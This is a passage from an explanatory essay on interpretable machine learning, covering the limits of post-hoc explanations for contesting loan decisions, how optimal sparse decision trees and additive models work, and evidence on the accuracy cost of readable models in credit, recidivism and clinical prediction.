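*The Hollow Explanation* (SmarterArticles, 2026) says three researchers in Germany have shown that the most popular explanation methods "cannot, by their mathematical nature" tell people whether a decision about them was wrong. The description fits Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), whose claim in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* is narrower.

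They distinguish two ways a refusal can be wrong. The applicant might have repaid the loan, which nobody can observe in advance. Or people with the same recorded facts as her might repay often enough to meet the lender's own standard. They then ask what she could prove by combining an explanation with a sound rule of thumb.

Suppose a counterfactual explanation shows that the scorer refuses her at 45% but would approve an otherwise identical person at 44.9%. She objects that such similar people should get the same decision. If she is right, one of the two decisions is wrong, but it may be the other person's approval. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that this kind of argument establishes an error somewhere near her case, and they give a counterexample to show that the error need not be in her case.

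LIME reveals less. If it gives higher income a positive weight for risk when higher income should lower risk, then the scorer's estimates are wrong for some similar cases, provided that LIME's simple model fits well enough. Those errors may be too small to change any decision. A third theorem covers Anchors, a method that looks for a few facts that almost always lead to the same decision in similar cases. Anchors can also reveal only that there is an error somewhere among similar cases.

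The proofs are convincing for the three methods and the rules of thumb they cover, but the report of them claims too much in two respects. The theorems don't cover SHAP, probably the best-known method, although Freiesleben and colleagues believe a wider analysis would reach the same conclusion. The researchers also deliberately set aside ethical objections. If an explanation correctly showed that the scorer had counted the applicant's ethnicity against her, she could contest the refusal without proving anything about her chances of repaying.

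The central point doesn't depend on the mathematics. An explanation describes the model, but whether the model is right about her depends on facts outside it. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore recommend other kinds of evidence. The lender could train 100 equally good models on the same data. If 70 refuse her and 30 approve her, at least 30 must be wrong about her, so the refusal is unreliable. She could also show that her records are wrong, or supply relevant facts the scorer never had, such as a signed contract for a better-paid job.

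Huang and Grote reach a similar conclusion about errors in the data. If the lender has counted a loan that the applicant already repaid, a letter saying only that she would have been approved without the late payment won't reveal the mistake. They suggest letting people ask the model a limited number of their own questions. If she could enter her true debts and see an approval, she would know that the mistake had caused the rejection.

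### Where these methods help

Developers have less need for an explanation that settles a dispute, because they can treat it as a lead and check it. Before Slack and colleagues disguised their classifier, LIME correctly identified race as the only feature behind its decision about one defendant, giving race a weight of −0.42 and every other feature a weight of zero. An honest developer who had built such a model by accident would have found the fault at once. Anyone can likewise confirm the race adjustment in the medical models by changing one word in a prompt.

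Applicants can benefit as well, particularly from counterfactual explanations. An applicant who is told "With debts of 39% of your income, you would have got the loan" may learn nothing about the other features or the scorer's calculation, but she has something to aim for. Langenbucher, in *Explainable AI as a Component of Building Trust*, argues that such statements might be useful in credit scoring. The lender can also fully verify the statement about debts by rerunning the scorer with 39% and everything else unchanged.

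However, the statement describes the scorer as it is today. If the lender retrains the scorer while the applicant spends a year paying off her debts, the limit may move to 35%. A careful lender would run the check before sending the letter and promise to honour the result long enough for her to act on it.

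## How decision trees and other readable models work

A lender that decides with a small decision tree can read the reason for a refusal from the tree, so it doesn't need LIME, SHAP or a counterfactual search to find it. But the choices people make when they build the tree affect both who gets a loan and what reason the others receive.

### Building a tree from 100 past loans

Suppose the lender has records of 100 past loans, 40 of which ended in default, meaning the borrower failed to repay. Each record gives the borrower's debts as a share of income and any late payments. The lender wants tests that separate the defaults from the repaid loans.

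Tree-building programs need a measure of how mixed a group of loans is. A common one is Gini impurity, the chance that two random draws from the group have different outcomes. If p is the share of loans that defaulted:

Gini impurity = 1 − p² − (1 − p)²

For all 100 loans, the impurity is 1 − 0.4² − 0.6², or 0.48. A group in which everyone repaid would have an impurity of 0, and an evenly divided group would have 0.5.

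The program tries every test it can make from the records. For each one, it calculates the average impurity of the two resulting groups, weighted by their size. The test "debts above 40% of income" gives a group of 40 loans with 28 defaults and a group of 60 with 12. Their impurities are 0.42 and 0.32, and the weighted average is 0.36. If a test for late payments gave 40 loans with 27 defaults and 60 with 13, its weighted average would be about 0.38, so the program would choose the test on debts, which has the lower average.

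It then repeats the search within each group. Among the 40 borrowers with high debts, testing for a late payment gives 25 loans with 22 defaults and 15 with 6, which lowers that group's impurity from 0.42 to 0.31. If the program stops there, each leaf gets the answer that would have been right for most of its loans:

| Leaf | Past loans | Defaults | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debts above 40%, late payment | 25 | 22 (88%) | Refuse |
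| Debts above 40%, no late payment | 15 | 6 (40%) | Approve |
| Debts of 40% or less | 60 | 12 (20%) | Approve |

The applicant, with debts at 45% of her income and one late payment, reaches the first leaf. Her letter can read, "Your debts are above 40% of your income and you have a late payment. Of the 25 past borrowers in that position, 22 did not repay." The first sentence includes every step in the tree's decision. The second gives the evidence the program based the rule on.

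### Searching for the best small tree

This method is called greedy because the program picks each test for its immediate benefit and never reconsiders it. The best-known tree-building programs, CART and C4.5, work this way. They are fast, but they can miss facts that matter only in combination. Suppose borrowers default only when they are paid weekly but repay monthly, or are paid monthly but repay weekly. If all four combinations of wage and instalment schedules are equally common, half of each wage group and half of each instalment group default. Neither test alone lowers the impurity, so a greedy program has no basis for choosing either as its first test, even though the two together predict every default.

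*Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second* (Babbar, McTavish and colleagues, 2025) proves that on some data a greedy tree is barely more accurate than a coin toss, while a tree found by a better search gets almost every case right. Such data are unusual. In earlier comparisons the paper cites, greedy trees were on average one or two percentage points less accurate than the best possible trees, though the gap reached ten points on some datasets.

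Greedy programs can also add tests that don't change any decisions. In the figures above, splitting the 60 borrowers with low debts by late payments would lower their impurity slightly, from 0.32 to 0.31. But most people in each new group repaid, so both leaves would be labeled "approve".

An optimal sparse tree avoids these problems because the program compares whole trees. It looks for the one with the lowest score:

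score = error rate + λ × number of leaves

The penalty λ is the price of each extra leaf. The lender's example gives these scores:

| Tree | Errors in 100 loans | Score if λ = 0.01 | Score if λ = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One leaf: approve everyone | 40 | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| Two leaves: test debts | 24 | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| Three leaves: test debts, then late payments | 21 | 0.24 | 0.33 |

The test for late payments prevents three errors in 100 loans, so it is worth including if the penalty per leaf is less than 0.03. A penalty of 0.01 would keep the test in the tree, while 0.04 would remove it. The applicant would be refused either way, but the choice of penalty changes the decision for somebody with the same debts and no late payment, who would get a loan from the larger tree and a refusal from the smaller one.

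### What faster searches made possible

Finding the best tree is NP-hard, because the number of possible trees grows very quickly with the number of features and the depth. With 100 yes-or-no features and up to five tests in a row, an exact search may have to consider around 3 × 10^11 smaller problems.

*Generalized and Scalable Optimal Sparse Decision Trees* (Lin, Zhong and colleagues, 2020) introduced a program called GOSDT, which can skip most of this work by proving that whole families of trees can't have the best score. In the leaf with 25 loans, for example, refusing everyone makes three errors. With a penalty of 0.04 per leaf, that leaf adds 0.07 to the score. Splitting it would create at least two leaves and add at least 0.08, even if it removed every error. GOSDT can therefore rule out splitting this leaf without testing any splits.

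GOSDT also saves time by recognising groups of loans it has seen before. Testing debts and then late payments isolates the same 25 loans as testing late payments and then debts, so GOSDT works out the best way to handle those loans only once. Unlike a greedy program, GOSDT can also show how close its tree is to the best possible one. When the search finishes, it has proved that no tree scores better on the past loans. If the lender stops it early, it reports how far the best tree so far could be from the optimum.

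On a standard test dataset called Monk 2, CART produced a tree with 16 leaves and GOSDT produced one with nine, according to *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021). At that time, the best exact methods could handle thousands of cases and tens of yes-or-no features in about ten minutes. Numerical features such as debt are harder to handle because every possible limit (39%, 40%, 41% and so on) becomes a separate yes-or-no feature.

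*Fast Sparse Decision Tree Optimization via Reference Ensembles* (2021) speeds up the search for a decision tree by using guesses from a collection of trees too large for anyone to read. The finished tree is still readable because the collection only helps to find it.

Babbar and colleagues found that the first tests in a tree matter most, and that a greedy choice near the leaves usually loses little accuracy. Their program, SPLIT, therefore searches carefully near the top and greedily below. On data about bicycle hire in Washington, GOSDT took about 1,000 seconds, SPLIT about ten and a simplified version about one, with almost no loss of accuracy. Researchers are still trying to handle larger problems. *Scaling Optimal Classification Trees via Adaptive Feature and Sample Reduction* (2026) reduces the number of features and past cases, and *Recursive Pricing and Incumbent Subtree Column Generation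 for Solving Optimal Classification Trees* (2026) assembles trees from candidate pieces that it generates as needed.

### Many trees that are almost as good

Often a great many trees score nearly as well as the best one. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (Arslan, van der Linden and colleagues, 2025) studies the Rashomon set, which contains every tree whose score is within a chosen margin of the best. If the lender's best score is 0.24 and the margin is 10%, the limit is 0.264, so the two-leaf tree, at 0.26, is in the set. The lender could reasonably choose that tree, accepting three more errors in 100 loans in exchange for a simpler rule.

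With only ten features and four tests in a row, the set can contain more than a trillion trees. Arslan and colleagues' program lists them from best to worst and runs up to 100 times as fast as the previous method, which produced them in no particular order. A lender can now ask for the best 1,000 trees and look for one that treats men and women more equally or leaves out a feature the lender would rather not use.

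Because so many trees perform almost equally well, a small change in the data can also change which one is best. Suppose two of the nine people with high debts and no late payment who repaid their loans had defaulted instead. Their leaf would then have eight defaults among 15 loans, and its answer would switch to "refuse". Everyone with debts above 40% would be refused, so the test for late payments would no longer affect any decision, and an optimal tree would drop it. Changing two loans in 100 would therefore remove the late payment from the applicant's reason, leaving only the debts.

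Her explanation would still accurately describe the tree used to refuse her. But if a slightly different set of past loans would have produced a different reason, the lender shouldn't present the reason she was given as an established fact about credit. It would help to compare equally good models, as Freiesleben and colleagues recommend. If nearly all the near-best trees also lead to a refusal, the decision is fairly secure even though the exact rule is not.

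### Rule lists, points and curves

Trees are the simplest readable models to draw, but there are others. A rule list is a series of if-then rules, of which the first that fits decides the case:

1. If debts are above 40% of income and there is a late payment, refuse.
2. Otherwise, if debts are above 30% and the applicant started her job less than three months ago, refuse.
3. Otherwise, approve.

The applicant's reason is the first rule. A reason from further down the list is more complicated than it looks, because the twelfth rule, for example, applies only to people whom the first eleven don't fit. Lin and colleagues recall that an earlier program, CORELS, could find the best rule list within a minute for problems that might previously have taken weeks. Optimising a tree is much harder.

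In a scoring system, each fact adds or subtracts a few points. The lender might give three points for debts above 40%, two for a late payment and one for less than a year in the current job, and refuse anyone with five or more. The applicant has been in her job for years, so the lender's reason for refusing her is "three points for your debts and two for your late payment make five, and our limit is four." A loan officer can work this out without a computer. Unlike the short rule list, a scoring system lets several small problems add up to a refusal.

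An additive model is similar, but it can use a whole curve for each feature instead of a few points. It adds the values from the curves to a starting value and converts the total z into a probability:

risk of default = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

Suppose the starting value is −1.0, debts of 45% of income add 0.8, and one late payment adds 0.6. The total is 0.4, a risk of about 60%, and the lender refuses anyone above 50%. Without the late payment, the total would be −0.2 and the risk 45%, so the applicant would be accepted. If the curve for debts adds only 0.3 at 40% of income, paying her debts down to that level would also be enough, because the total would be −0.1 and the risk about 48%. She can work out the effect of either change from the curves.

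An explainable boosting machine is an additive model that learns its curves gradually. It takes the features in turn, using each one alone to fit a very small tree to the remaining errors. After thousands of rounds, it adds up the small trees for debts to make one curve, and does the same for each other feature. It can also learn a grid of values for a pair of features. If the combination of high debts and a late payment is worse than the sum of their separate effects, the grid might add another 0.3.

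The numbers in her letter would resemble SHAP values, but they would be the actual terms the model adds up. SHAP had to split the combined effect of two facts between them, which hid it from the applicant. An additive model either has no such effect or shows it as a separate term. Anyone can check the sum for one applicant, but few people could keep a whole model with 50 curves and 30 grids in mind.

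### Tests that the decision didn't need

For people approved despite high debts, the path through the lender's tree is a strange reason for the decision. It reads "debts above 40% of income, no late payment", as if high debts had helped. People with low debts get a loan too, so having no late payment is enough for approval.

Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022) show in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* that unnecessary tests are very common in the paths of decision trees. In one published tree for judging positions in noughts and crosses, a path contains five tests, but two of them are enough to determine the result. They examined several published trees that programs had optimised to be small, and 55% to 75% of the paths in them contained at least one unnecessary test.

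Rearranging the tests doesn't always help. If the lender tested late payments first, the odd reason would move to people who have a late payment but low debts. Izza and colleagues prove more generally that when any one of *m* facts is enough for a "yes", every tree that gets all cases right has a path with *m* tests where a single fact would do.

They conclude that decision trees should not count as interpretable if that means giving short explanations. This seems too strong, since they also provide a quick remedy. A computer takes each test on the path in turn and removes it if nobody who matches the path on the remaining tests could reach a leaf with the opposite answer. For the people approved despite high debts, it removes the test on debts and keeps the one on late payments. For our refused applicant, it removes nothing, because she would have got the loan if either fact had been different.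 A lender should run this check before copying a path into a letter.

### When a tree is too big to read

People can follow a small decision tree, but trees soon become harder to follow as they grow. *On Explaining Decision Trees* (2020) compares two tree-building programs on a dataset about reoffending. One produced a tree with 53 leaves, and the other produced a tree with 306 leaves and paths of up to 15 tests. A judge checking whether the larger tree was reasonable would have to consider 306 rules, one for each leaf.

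Babbar and colleagues cite two older studies in which people understood decision trees better when the trees had fewer leaves. In one of them, people also preferred deep trees to shallow ones with the same number of leaves. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), which compares many kinds of readable model, limits the depth of its standard trees so that a person can work through them.

A random forest combines the answers of many decision trees, each built from a different sample of the data. With 500 trees and ten tests on each path, one decision involves 5,000 tests. Each test is as simple as "debts above 40%", but the applicant can't use a list of 5,000 as a reason.

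Some researchers try to make trees smaller by putting more into each test. Suppose people with debts of 0% are risky because they have no borrowing history, and people with debts above 40% are risky too. An ordinary tree needs two tests on debt to pick out both groups. In *Empowering Decision Trees via Shape Function Branching* (2025), a single test can divide a feature's whole range into several parts and send both groups the same way. *Literati* (2026), which searches for the best trees of this kind, points out that people can still read such a test because it uses one feature and they can draw it as a graph. That seems right when the graph has two or three steps, but a tree whose graphs have 20 steps is no easier to understand than an ordinary tree, even though it has fewer tests.

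The features also have to mean something to the reader, which "customer segment 7" did not. *Fairness-Aware and Interpretable Policy Learning* (2025) warns that the same problem can arise when a program transforms a familiar feature before setting a limit on it.

### A clear rule can still be a bad one

A readable model can discriminate too. Suppose the lender's tree tests whether the applicant works part-time. In many countries more women than men do, so the test could act as a proxy for gender, and the lender would refuse women more often although no test mentions gender. Anyone who reads the tree can see the test, object to it and ask for evidence that it is necessary. The lender could then search the near-best trees for one without it. But to recognise the problem, the reader has to know that part-time work and gender are connected, because the tree doesn't contain that information.

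A lender also can't tell from a tree whether the tree's rule is right. In the example, 22 of 25 people with high debts and a late payment defaulted. Perhaps high debts leave people unable to cope with a setback. Or perhaps most of the 22 worked at one factory that closed, in which case the figure is little help in predicting whether an applicant who works somewhere else will default. The tree would be the same in both cases. The records also cover only people the lender gave loans to, so they can't show how many of those it turned away would have repaid.

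The answers in the leaves depend on value judgments as well as data. The scores above treat every error as equally bad. If a default costs the lender twice as much as turning away a reliable customer, the answer in the leaf with six defaults among 15 loans should be "refuse", because approving everyone there costs 12 units and refusing everyone costs nine. GOSDT can take such weights into account, but a person has to choose them, and that person needs to answer an applicant who asks why high debts count so heavily.

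### Do people make better decisions with a readable model?

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people use a model more wisely when they can see how it works. Across four experiments, 3,800 participants recruited online estimated the prices of New York flats with help from a simple model that added up weighted features rather than using a decision tree.

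In the first experiment, 1,250 people were divided at random into five groups. Four groups had a model that used either two or eight features, with its weights either shown or hidden. The fifth had no model. The researchers chose flats for which the two-feature and eight-feature models gave almost identical predictions, so differences between the groups with a model came from how it looked. After ten practice flats, the people with a model saw 12 more. For each, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then gave their own estimate of the price.

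People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were the best at guessing its predictions. But they followed their model's predictions no more closely than people who had the eight-feature model with its weights hidden. Participants would have done better to copy the model, which was more accurate than they were on ordinary flats.

The last two flats were unusual. One had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 per bathroom, so its prediction was far too high. People who could see the weights corrected this error less than people who couldn't. For the other flat, which had one bedroom and two bathrooms, the groups moved away from the model's prediction by similar amounts. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices a tenth as high, gave much the same results.

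This probably happened because the extra numbers distracted people from the odd features of the flat, as the later experiments suggest. In the third, 1,000 people estimated all the prices before they saw any model, and those who then saw the weights were no worse at correcting the errors than those who didn't. In the fourth, with 800 people, some participants saw a warning that the flat had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Seeing the weights again made people worse at correcting the model if they had no warning, but the researchers found no significant difference among those who were warned.

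These results are a good reason not to assume that a readable model will make loan officers more careful. They don't show that a tree would have the same effect, and experienced lending professionals might do better than members of the public guessing house prices. The experiments also didn't test whether a readable model helps an applicant check a decision already made about her, which is what she needs to do. She has only one case to check and a strong interest in finding a mistake.

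Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues could read the model, so they saw that it added $350,000 per bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms. They used this to design flats whose prices it would get badly wrong, which they note would have been harder with a black box. An auditor could study the lender's model in the same way and look for applicants for whom it would give absurd results, before any of them applied.

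## How much accuracy a readable model costs

Many researchers have assumed that a readable model must make many more wrong decisions, which would make its advantages less attractive. In 2001 Leo Breiman, who helped create the tree-building program CART, wrote that accuracy generally requires more complex methods. He gave trees an A+ for interpretability but only a B for prediction. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, replies that Breiman was grading CART, a greedy program from 1984, not decision trees in general. Better trees may have existed that computers of the time could not find.

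### Rudin's argument

Rudin's earlier paper on high-stakes decisions makes the best-known case for readable models. In outline, it runs as follows:

1. A post-hoc explanation of an opaque model is never fully faithful, so people can't rely on it.
2. When the data are structured (rows and columns) and the features mean something to people, readable models often predict about as well as opaque ones.
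3. Mistakes about bail, medical treatment or credit can do serious harm, and people find them more easily in a model they can read.
4. For such decisions, therefore, nobody should use an opaque model if an equally accurate readable one exists.

The paper's title sounds absolute, but Rudin rejects opaque models only for tasks that a readable model can do. She accepts that some high-stakes decisions may be beyond any readable model, but reports that she hadn't met one in her work on healthcare, criminal justice, energy and finance. Her argument also leaves open how much accuracy a lender should give up when the readable model is slightly worse.

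She suggests turning the conclusion into a legal rule for certain high-stakes decisions. A weaker alternative would let organisations use opaque models but make them report how accurate readable ones were on the same task. A lender with an opaque scorer would then have to build a readable model as well, and everyone could see how much more accurate the opaque one was, if at all.

### Why there is often a simple model among the good ones

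The second premise is a claim about data, and one theory suggests why it might be true. The theory extends the Rashomon set from near-best trees to near-best models of any kind, for example all those within one percentage point of the lowest error. In *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019) argue that a large set probably contains a simple model, because simple functions can often approximate complicated ones. If the set includes a complicated model and every model reasonably close to it, it is likely to include a simple approximation too. They can prove this only under assumptions about how good the approximations are.

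Large sets are common when outcomes are noisy, meaning that people with the same recorded facts can end up differently. Suppose the lender records three yes-or-no facts, which divide its past borrowers into eight groups of equal size:

| Group | Share who defaulted | Best answer |
|---|---|---|
| High debts and a late payment (two groups) | 80% | Refuse |
| Neither (two groups) | 20% | Approve |
| High debts only, recent change of job | 52% | Refuse |
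| High debts only, same job | 48% | Approve |
| Late payment only, recent change of job | 48% | Approve |
| Late payment only, same job | 52% | Refuse |

There are 256 possible rules, since each group can get either answer. The best one is awkward to state and misjudges 34% of borrowers. The lender's small tree, which refuses only people with both high debts and a late payment, misjudges 35%. It is one of eleven rules within one percentage point of the best.

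Without the noise, everybody in the groups marked "refuse" would default and everybody else would repay. The best rule would then make no mistakes, and no other rule would come within a percentage point of its accuracy. The tree would get two of the eight groups wrong, making it 25 percentage points less accurate than the best rule, compared with one point when there was noise.

*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes a further effect of noise, which is that it leads analysts to choose simpler models. Noise makes a model's measured error vary more from one sample to the next, so models that fit past cases closely do worse on new ones. Analysts see this when they test on held-back cases, and they switch to simpler kinds of model. Among those, a larger share are nearly as good as the best. The researchers proved some of these steps under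 stated assumptions and found the last one in 19 datasets. The lender in the example would need roughly 10,000 past loans to distinguish the one-point difference between the best rule and the tree from chance. With only 100 loans, the lender would have no good evidence that the rule is more accurate than the tree.

The theory also suggests a quick test. If a neural network, a random forest and a simple weighted sum all score about the same on the lender's data, the Rashomon set may well be large, and a search for a readable model is probably worthwhile. But similar scores don't guarantee that the search will succeed. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) acknowledges that it is easy to construct data with an extremely small Rashomon set.

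### Predicting rearrest

The most famous comparison involves COMPAS, a proprietary score used in American courts. The rule-list program CORELS produced three rules from data on defendants in Broward County, Florida. They predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. The list predicts no arrest for everyone else.

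*Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2017) reports that, in ten tests on cases held back from training, lists of this kind were right 66.5% of the time on average and COMPAS 66.0%. The results varied by about two points from test to test, so the two were effectively tied. In *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* (2018), Dressel and Farid got nearly the same performance as COMPAS from a weighted sum of two features, which Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018) identifies as age and the number of prior convictions.

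The company that sells COMPAS, equivant, objected in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that the risk score uses six inputs, not the 137 that Dressel and Farid mention. It also wrote that they had probably developed and tested their two-feature model on the same sample. This second objection doesn't apply to the rule lists, which were tested on cases not used to build them, although from the same county.

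The first complaint also affects Rudin's point about typing errors. Rudin calculates that if clerks mistype 1% of entries, over half of all COMPAS forms will contain an error, because each form has more than 130 entries. The chance of at least one error is 73% with 130 entries and 6% with six. If equivant is right that the risk score uses only six inputs, most of those errors would be in answers that don't affect it.

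A tie with COMPAS is also limited evidence that readable models are as accurate as complex machine-learning models. Experts designed COMPAS by hand, and it is opaque mainly because it is secret. The comparison shows that courts gained no accuracy from the secrecy, but not how well a large neural network could predict reoffending from the same data. Rudin does cite other studies in which standard machine-learning methods and readable models predicted reoffending about equally well.

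Accuracy may also not be the right measure. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, repeated Dressel and Farid's experiment and found an accuracy of 65% for COMPAS and 68% for logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum into a probability. About 48% of these defendants were rearrested, so predicting "no arrest" for everyone would have been right 52% of the time.

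They then used data from another state, where only 9% of people returned to prison. Giving their model 15 facts about each person instead of five hardly changed its accuracy. Almost nobody had a risk above 50%, so the best yes-or-no prediction was "no" for nearly everyone with either set of facts. But the extra facts did help the model rank people by risk, which accuracy does not measure. With them, the half of the group rated riskiest included 80% of those who returned to prison.

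### The FICO challenge

In 2018 FICO held a competition using data it released on about 10,000 applications for credit secured on people's homes, with 23 facts from each applicant's credit record. About half the applicants later fell badly behind on their payments. According to Rudin, the organisers asked entrants to build a black box and then explain it because they didn't expect a readable model to do well.

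*AI Explainability 360* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2021) reports that a team from IBM entered two rules with three conditions each in a competition and won first place. The rules were 72% accurate, compared with about 74% for the best model of any kind. The judges asked data scientists to predict each model's output from its explanations, and scored entries on how often the data scientists were right and how quickly they answered.

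*A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2021) later compared many models on the same data. Its table gives a second measure, the AUC, which is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen person who defaulted than to a randomly chosen person who repaid. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Model | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
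| Chen and colleagues' additive model | 73.8% | 0.81 |
| XGBoost (many small trees added together) | 73.2% | 0.80 |
| Logistic regression | 73.1% | 0.80 |
| Best neural network | 73.1% | 0.80 |
| Single tree built by CART | 71.2% | 0.77 |
| Two-rule model of the kind IBM entered | 71.1% | 0.62 |

The first four are too close to separate. The additive model is readable, so readability need not reduce accuracy on these data. Chen and colleagues were testing their own model, but ordinary logistic regression did nearly as well.

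The simplest models did lose accuracy. A difference of two percentage points means 200 more wrong predictions for every 10,000 applicants. The two rules also give only a yes or a no, which explains their low AUC. If the lender had money for only half of the people the rules approve, it couldn't use the rules to pick the safest half. CART's tree was also significantly worse than the additive model, although a program that searches for the best tree might have reduced the gap.

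Data preparation affected accuracy more than the choice among the top models did. The researchers divided each number into ranges, for example by replacing the length of a credit history in months with answers to questions such as "is it under 48 months?" Every method then did better, and XGBoost's accuracy rose from 70.9% to 73.2%. Additive and linear models gain from this because risk rarely rises in a straight line. The FICO data already suited readable models because each of its 23 features had a clear meaning, as *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (2018) points out.

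In *It's Just Not That Simple*, Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022) found no direct trade-off between accuracy and explainability on public-policy data, which supports Rudin. But they also tested how well people understood the models, for example by asking them to anticipate an output, and found that the supposedly readable models were no easier to understand than the black boxes. This fits the experiments on New York flats, where seeing a model's weights did not help people use it well.

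### The pneumonia model that treated asthma as good news

A test of accuracy can only compare a model's predictions with the records, which are sometimes a poor guide to the decision. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a project from the 1990s in which researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. One model, which produced readable rules, learned that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying.

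The pattern in the data was real because doctors had usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have denied patients with asthma the treatment that had kept them alive.

The most accurate model was a neural network, with an AUC of 0.86 compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The researchers still chose logistic regression for use with patients. They had found the asthma pattern only because they could read it in the rules, and they worried that the network had learned other dangerous patterns that nobody could see. Caruana and colleagues later trained an additive model on pneumonia data and found that it predicted about as well as opaque alternatives. It also learned that asthma lowers risk, but a doctor could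 see the term for asthma and correct it.

Correcting the asthma pattern would probably make the model look worse in a test on past patients, since those with asthma did die less often. But the corrected model would be safer for deciding who should go home. Part of an opaque model's measured advantage may come from similar patterns.

*When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (Zhang and Coston, 2026) calls the underlying problem decision dependency, meaning that earlier decisions affected the outcomes in the data. The hospital wanted to know the risk of death without intensive care, but its records showed the risk under the care patients had received. One remedy is to train only on patients who didn't receive intensive care. This works if there are enough of them and they are otherwise comparable to those who did. If every patient with asthma went to intensive care, there would be no asthma patients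 left to train on. People could find the problem here because the model was readable, but they needed medical knowledge to recognise it.

### Language models and tables

A lender can also put an applicant's ten facts into sentences and ask a language model for a prediction, and researchers have tried the equivalent with patients. *REACT-LLM* (2025) reports results for 15 language models on seven clinical prediction tasks. None beat the best conventional methods, which were XGBoost, random forests and logistic regression, except on one measure for one task, where Google's Gemini 2 Flash scored 0.854 against 0.847 for a random forest. These language models are now old, and the researchers prompted them without training them for the tasks, so newer or specially trained models might do better.

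Zhang and Coston cite a study by Mallari and colleagues in which language models were also generally less accurate than traditional models at predicting reoffending. A lender that uses a language model to predict default from ten columns may therefore lose accuracy as well as readability.

Opaque models can still be more accurate on tabular data. *AI for pRedicting Exacerbations in KIDs with aSthma (AIRE-KIDS)* (2025) cites several clinical studies in which tree-based models outperformed logistic regression. This is stronger evidence against logistic regression than against readable models in general, because an additive model with curves or a well-chosen decision tree can capture patterns that a weighted sum can't. How well these readable models do on a particular dataset can only be determined by testing them on it.

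### What the notes contain

The comparison changes when the model can also use notes. *Large Language Models as Unified Multimodal Learners for Clinical Prediction* (2026) tested language models after further training on three medical tasks. They outperformed a boosted-tree model built for practical use at predicting whether a transplant would fail. Combining the patient's notes with the table raised one model's AUC from 0.88 to 0.90.

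The gap was larger for ambulance notes, which are short and full of abbreviations. In sorting emergency patients, DeepSeek-R1 had a macro F1 score of 0.56, against 0.40 for a more conventional system that combined text with other data. Macro F1 accounts for both missed cases and false alarms and gives each category equal weight. Neither system was readable, so we can't tell from these results how far behind a small decision tree would have been, but it could hardly have used the notes without help.

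These results are some evidence against one of Rudin's claims. Her 2025 paper divides prediction problems into noisy ones, such as who will reoffend, and non-noisy ones, such as whether a photograph contains a chair. She writes that complex neural networks dominate on non-noisy problems but haven't made noticeable progress on many noisy ones, "because they can't". Predicting whether a transplant will fail is surely a noisy problem, yet a neural network did better at it than the boosted trees.

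The likely reason is that noise depends on the information a model is given. Two applicants may be identical in the lender's table, with debts of 45% and one late payment, while the notes on them show that one paid late because she was in hospital and the other has stopped answering the phone. With only the table, the difference in what they do next looks like chance. The Rashomon set argument applies to models that use the same features, so it can't show that a model restricted to the table will be as accurate as one that also uses the notes. *Training Large Language Models to Predict Clinical Events* (2026) likewise says that doctors' and nurses' notes contain predictive information that structured variables don't fully capture.

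The lender could close some of this gap by adding a column, such as "late payment with a documented medical reason", and building a new tree. A clerk or a language model could fill in the column. In *A Neurosymbolic Multimodal Framework for 30-Day Diabetic Readmission Prediction* (2026), language models only convert the free text of medical records into categories and yes-or-no variables, and a separate boosted-tree model makes the prediction. The lender could replace the boosted-tree model with a readable tree. How the language model interprets the notes would still be opaque, but anyone could check the entry in the new column against the file.

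Such entries need checking. *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026) tested language models on questions about the records of 183 patients. Among the DeepSeek models, accuracy rose from 50.4% for the smallest to 94.8% for the largest, which got about one answer in 20 wrong.

### Tasks without a readable rival

Images and speech are harder to turn into columns, because a single pixel or a hundredth of a second of sound means nothing on its own. The model has to construct its own features, and neural networks have made their largest gains on this kind of data. Rudin describes networks that are still partly readable. They identify a bird by comparing parts of the photograph with parts of earlier photographs, such as the throat of a known sparrow, and are about as accurate as the networks they were adapted from. A person can see which parts the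 network matched, but a neural network still computes how similar they are, so these models are less readable than a decision tree.

For other tasks, there is no readable alternative. Suppose the lender wants a one-page summary of a 40-page loan file. A decision tree can only give answers already stored in its leaves, and nobody can store a summary of every possible file. Rudin's conclusion doesn't rule out an opaque model here, because its condition isn't met.

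A lender that uses a language model to write a summary doesn't necessarily need one to decide on the loan, even though the same software can do both. The decision is a separate task, and it may have a readable alternative even though the summary has none.

### Labour, features and gaming

Rudin accepts that building a readable model that is just as accurate as an opaque one can take considerable computing time and expertise, and that many organisations have no analysts with the right training. One of her collaborators spent months trying to build a medical scoring system by hand. Arya and colleagues describe a semiconductor manufacturer whose engineers wanted a small decision tree. To make the tree accurate enough, the IBM team had to train a neural network first and use it to guide the tree's training, which improved the tree's performance by about 13%.

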